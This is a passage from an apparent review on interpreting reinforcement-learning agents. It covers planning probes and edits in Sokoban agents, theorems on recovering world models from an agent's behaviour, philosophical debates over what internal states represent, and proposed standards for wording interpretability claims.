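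Editing the channels also worked better than editing along the probes' directions. Taufeeque and colleagues measured how often an edit could make the agent take a different action that they had chosen. For box movements, editing the channels worked 86.3% of the time and using probes 82.5%. For the agent's own movements, the figures were 53.2% and 20.7%. They explain that a probe also gives weight to channels that only correlate with the plan. The low figures for the agent's movements are consistent with the earlier success with its path, because Bush and colleagues used specially designed levels, whereas this test included many moments when the agent was pushing a box and its own path channels had no effect.

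A description that fits an agent's policy may not fit the internal states that produce it. In Sokoban, each step lowers the agent's reward by 0.1, and the agent usually takes the shorter of two routes. Its path channels do not record how long a route is, though an onlooker might say that it wants to save steps. Shorter routes tend to win because they connect a box to a target sooner. Taufeeque and colleagues used this knowledge to make the agent take the longer of two routes. "It prefers shorter routes" accurately describes most of what the policy does, but the network does not compare the lengths of routes.

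Networks can also behave similarly but compute differently. *Temporal Recurrence Favors Fewer Layers* (2026) applied Bush and colleagues' probes for the agent's moves to Sokoban networks of different depths. The networks solved nearly the same share of levels, but the shallower one seemed to plan less before its first move and catch up over the next few steps.

Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, found that the chess network Leela could process information about positions up to seven moves ahead, but that this depended heavily on the position. According to *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025), learned priors can override the network's look-ahead, so a researcher who decodes a good sequence of moves from the network cannot assume that it will play them.

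Finding a plan also seems easier than showing what it does. Du and Chung (2026), in *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?*, gave teams of AI research agents a trained Sokoban agent and asked them whether it plans, without giving them Bush and colleagues' results. On average, the teams rediscovered 75.8% of those results. They did best at probing and worse at interventions, and they missed that the agent plans from both ends.

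### A model of the world in the policy

These studies all required access to the network. In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove that any agent able to achieve a wide enough range of long-term goals must contain a model of its environment, and that an observer can recover this model from the agent's choices without access to the network. The model is an estimate of the environment's transition probabilities, P(s′ | s, a), which give the probability that the agent will arrive in situation s′ if it takes action a in situation s.

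The theorem makes these assumptions:

- The environment has finitely many situations, the agent can get from any of them to any other, and the probabilities never change. At least two actions are available.
- The agent observes its whole situation and does not choose at random.
- The agent takes a goal as an input. A goal can be a sequence of up to n sub-goals, or a choice between such sequences. Whatever the goal, the agent's chance of success is at least (1 − δ) times the best possible chance, where δ is its failure rate.

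Under these assumptions, the recovered estimate P̂ satisfies

|P̂ − P| ≤ √[ 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ]

Suppose a step on a slippery floor succeeds with probability 0.9, the agent can handle up to 101 sub-goals, and δ is 0.1. The error is then at most √(0.18/90), or about 0.045. This bound shrinks as the agent becomes more reliable or can handle longer goals. For an event with probability 0.01, the bound is about 0.015, which is larger than the probability itself, so the agent may have learned very little about rare events.

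In the proof, the agent chooses between two bets. In one version, if it starts by pressing a red button, it must then succeed on at most k of ten slippery steps. If it starts with a blue button, it must succeed on more than k. A capable agent presses the button for the easier goal. If each step succeeds with probability 0.7, the chance of at most six successes is 0.35 and the chance of at most seven is 0.62. The agent therefore switches from blue to red when k reaches seven, and the observer can infer that each step succeeds with a probability of about 7/10.

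Richens and colleagues tested this on agents in a random environment with 20 situations and five actions. The agents failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption, but the recovered models were still accurate on average.

A second theorem concerns short-sighted agents, which are perfect at goals they must reach immediately after their first action, but not necessarily at others. By contrast, their choices need not reveal anything about the transition probabilities. The T-maze agent also falls outside the main theorem, because it has only one goal and does not observe its whole situation.

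*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the result to agents that choose partly at random, cannot fully observe their environment, or have a narrower range of goals. The result still does not apply to the T-maze agent, because a single goal is too few.

Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *World Models in Pieces*, question how many agents meet the original standard. They prove that if a suboptimal agent chooses actions based only on its current situation and goal, then for any failure rate below 1, there is a goal long enough to make the agent fail more often than that. They therefore test an agent's knowledge of one transition at a time. An agent might accurately model what happens at a locked door but model the rest of the building very poorly.

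### Why recovering a model is not finding a representation

A policy can determine the transition probabilities even if no state in the network represents them, just as a railway timetable that lists no distances lets a reader who knows the speed of the trains work out how far apart the towns are. A table that listed a good action for every goal and history would satisfy the theorem as well as a planner would. Richens and colleagues say explicitly that they prove only that the policy encodes a model, and that their proof does not show whether the agent uses the model to plan or what the agent knows.

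Networks with different internal arrangements can produce the same policy, so recovering a model of the environment from an agent's policy supports a weaker claim than finding an internal state that carries the information and guides action. An agent may also represent its surroundings well but plan so badly that nobody could recover the model from its choices. A probe of its internal states might still find the model.

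*Inverting the Bellman Equation* (Letcher, Fellows and colleagues, 2026) recovers models from an agent's action values instead of its choices. This may be impossible if the agent has learned values for only one goal. Suppose two squares of a maze are each three steps from the reward, and the discount factor is 0.9. Both squares have a value of 0.9³ = 0.73, so the values can't be used to tell which of the two a move leads to. If the agent also learns values for a second goal that is two steps from one square and five from the other, the squares have different values for that goal, 0.81 and 0.59, and can be told apart.

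They tried this on an agent trained to move a simulated robot arm to four positions. The recovered model was good enough that new policies trained inside it reached particular speeds almost as well as possible. The original agent had never pursued a speed, so its values contained information that it had never needed to use in this way. Letcher and colleagues call such a model the agent's "beliefs", in inverted commas, which seems appropriately cautious.

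Richens and colleagues also criticize interventions. They argue that a researcher who edits an agent's states to show that it has a world model must expect the agent to adapt sensibly to the edit, which amounts to assuming that it already has a causal model. This criticism has some force against anyone who takes such adaptation for granted, but less against Bush and colleagues, who measured how often the agent followed their edits and found that it sometimes did not.

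*An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) points out that "world model" is an ambiguous term. It can mean a network that predicts what will happen next, a video generator or a learned simulator, among other things. Naderi, Akherati and Chen (2026) use it in another sense in *Visualizing the World Model in an Agent's Value Function*. They changed one detail at a time in scenes from Crafter, a simplified two-dimensional version of Minecraft, and watched how a model-free agent's value function responded. The value function had learned to distinguish a diamond being present from the agent being able to collect it, which typically takes a pickaxe. This shows that the value depends on the right combination of facts, but it does not show that the agent could predict what would happen if it swung the pickaxe.

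### Whose sentence is it?

An intervention can show that a state guides the agent's moves without showing which sentence best describes that state. The researchers' description is "a box will be pushed up off this square", but in Sokoban a box pushed up off a square always arrives on the square above, so "a box will arrive on the next square from below" would be just as accurate. No experiment with the ordinary game could separate the two descriptions. Taufeeque and colleagues describe similar states conditionally, as indicating where a box will go if it reaches the square, and also compare them to values, which indicate how good a push would be. The same activity could therefore be a forecast, an instruction or an evaluation.

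Philosophers illustrate this problem with a frog that snaps at small dark things moving past it, which are usually flies. Some state in the frog's visual system triggers the snap, and that state might mean "fly", "food" or "small dark moving thing". The frog also snaps at a pellet flicked past it. This is a mistake if the state means "fly" or "food", but not if it means "small dark moving thing".

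If a state meant whatever causes it, the frog's state would mean "fly or pellet", and the frog could never be wrong. Jerry Fodor called this the disjunction problem, and *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) discusses it. Many philosophers have answered it by appealing to functions. On the teleological theories described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content*, what a state represents depends at least partly on what some system is *for*. The frog's state helped its ancestors survive by getting them food, so perhaps it means "food". But it did so by responding to small dark moving things, so the same history also supports "small dark moving thing". *Beyond Black Dots and Nutritious Things* says that this problem has played a leading role in convincing people that the teleological approach might fail.

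For a trained agent, training is the obvious counterpart of evolution. Rusanen, Lappi and colleagues (2021, *Synthese*) start from the problem every active organism faces of deciding what to do next in a changing environment. If a state's content comes from its contribution to solving that problem, the history of rewards that shaped the state should determine what it represents. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) considers a similar idea for language models, whose weights might get their functions from their role in reducing errors during training. One advantage of the proposal is that researchers can keep a complete record of training, while no such record exists of what the frog's ancestors ate.

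Even a complete record of an agent's training may not settle what its internal states are about. Researchers know everything relevant about the training history of the agent in the CoinRun game, where the coin was always at the right-hand end during training. The program that gave the reward checked for the coin, so a theory based on what produced the reward would imply that the agent's states were about coins. But the agent had learned to respond to something else, and a theory based on what the network detects would imply that its states were about that instead.

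Making content depend entirely on the past is also odd. Donald Davidson imagined Swampman, who comes into existence by chance as an exact duplicate of a person. On a purely historical theory, Swampman's states have no content, although he behaves exactly as the person would. Likewise, if a faulty disk happened to produce the weights of the trained Sokoban agent, every probe and edit would give the same results, but on this theory the agent's states would represent nothing. According to *The Concept of Representation in ML*, the philosopher Nicholas Shea accepts that a new Swampman would not have settled content straight away. This position is consistent, but it means that a researcher who has only the network cannot find out whether its states represent anything.

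Two further objections concern the comparison with evolution. The first, noted in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, is that mutations are random, whereas training adjusts weights in the direction that reduces error. That difference need not matter much, since *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023) describes both learning and selection as sources of functions. The second objection is more serious. *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis* (2026) argues that teleological theories explain which content a representation has, but not how something becomes a representation. The Sokoban network started with random weights, and its plans became easier to decode as training went on, but nothing in its history of rewards marks when a number in the network first represented a push.

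Perhaps no theory will identify a single sentence that correctly states what an internal state represents. Frances Egan, in a comment on the blog post *Was Psychosemantics a Failure?*, says that none of the leading naturalistic theories picks out content as fine-grained and definite as people assume mental representations have. Experiments can still rule out some interpretations. The edits to the Sokoban agent give good reason to interpret a given state as "up" rather than "left". To test whether the state is about the box or only the agent's own steps, a researcher could look at squares that the agent crosses without pushing anything.

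### Probe labels as dot quotes

Labels of this kind resemble Sellars's dot quotes, which classify a word or thought by naming an English expression with the same role. The comparison is this reference's own. Bush and colleagues classify their network's state by likening it to something a human player might say, such as "a box will be pushed up". They do not suggest that the network contains those words. The player would say this because of where the boxes and walls are, infer where the box will be next, and then go and push it. The network's state also depends on the layout of the board, spreads to neighbouring squares along the path and leads to the push.

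A probe alone establishes much less than this, since it would label m, the idle copy in the T-maze agent, "left" as easily as d. To assign a state a role, a researcher also needs to know what the state does. Interventions provide some of that evidence, and Taufeeque and colleagues' study of the weights provides more.

Even then, the likeness is partial. The label "never" means that no box will leave the square for the rest of the game, a general statement containing a negation, but the network state given this label may be only low activity in every direction. The player could also deny her sentence, ask whether it is true or give a reason for it, and the network has no equivalent of these acts.

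Errors are also counted differently, because the researchers base the correct label on what the agent eventually does. A change of plan therefore counts as a mistake by the probe, even though the state may have accurately recorded the plan at the time. If the player said "I'll push this box up" and then thought of something better, nobody would say that she had misdescribed her intention.

Finally, a probe with five labels assigns one of them to every state, even a state that none of them fits. In that case, a researcher can follow Sellars's advice and describe the state's role directly, as Taufeeque and colleagues do with their path channels.

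### Wording claims about policies and states

The table matches some common claims with the evidence each needs. Like the rules that follow, it is a working proposal, not an established standard.

| Claim | Evidence needed |
|---|---|
| "The policy goes to the side with more cues." | Behaviour in varied mazes, including some where other simple rules predict a different turn |
| "The policy encodes how likely a step is to succeed." | A method that recovers the probability from the agent's choices |
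| "The leading side is decodable from this state." | A probe that works on new runs and beats a probe trained on raw observations |
| "The network uses this state to choose its turn." | Edits that change the turn as predicted, more often than random edits of the same size |
| "This state represents where the reward is." | Evidence of use, tests that exclude rivals such as "turn left", and an account of when the state would be wrong |
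| "The agent plans." | States that predict several future steps, signs that it improves or drops bad plans, and edits to a plan that change what it does |
| "The agent believes that the reward is on the left." | Everything needed for "represents", and evidence that the agent revises the state when the cues change and uses it for more than one purpose |

The first rule is to specify whether a claim is about an agent's policy or its internal state. Behavioural measures and the theorem of Richens and colleagues support claims about the policy, while a probe supports a claim about an internal state. The sentence "The agent knows the layout of the maze" does not specify which of the two has been tested.

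A writer should also say where the label came from. Readers can tell that researchers chose the categories from a sentence like "We trained a probe to predict the direction of the next push." Writing "the network thinks in terms of pushes" suggests that the researchers discovered them. The writer should also mention any other label that would fit the evidence equally well. Anyone who uses "world model" should say whether it means a record of the present situation, a way of predicting the next one, or probabilities that an observer calculated from the agent's choices.

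Mental verbs need particular care in captions, where a reader sees a single example. One of Bush and colleagues' captions says the agent concludes that a route is infeasible. The picture itself shows that the decoded arrows along a blocked route disappeared and a longer route replaced them. A writer can report this first and then call it evaluation if experiments support the word.

Success rates and the conditions in which researchers measured them belong next to the claim they support. "Editing the third layer sent the box by the longer route in 80.6% of attempts, in levels designed for the purpose" is better than "the agent's plans control its behaviour", because readers can see that about one edit in five failed.
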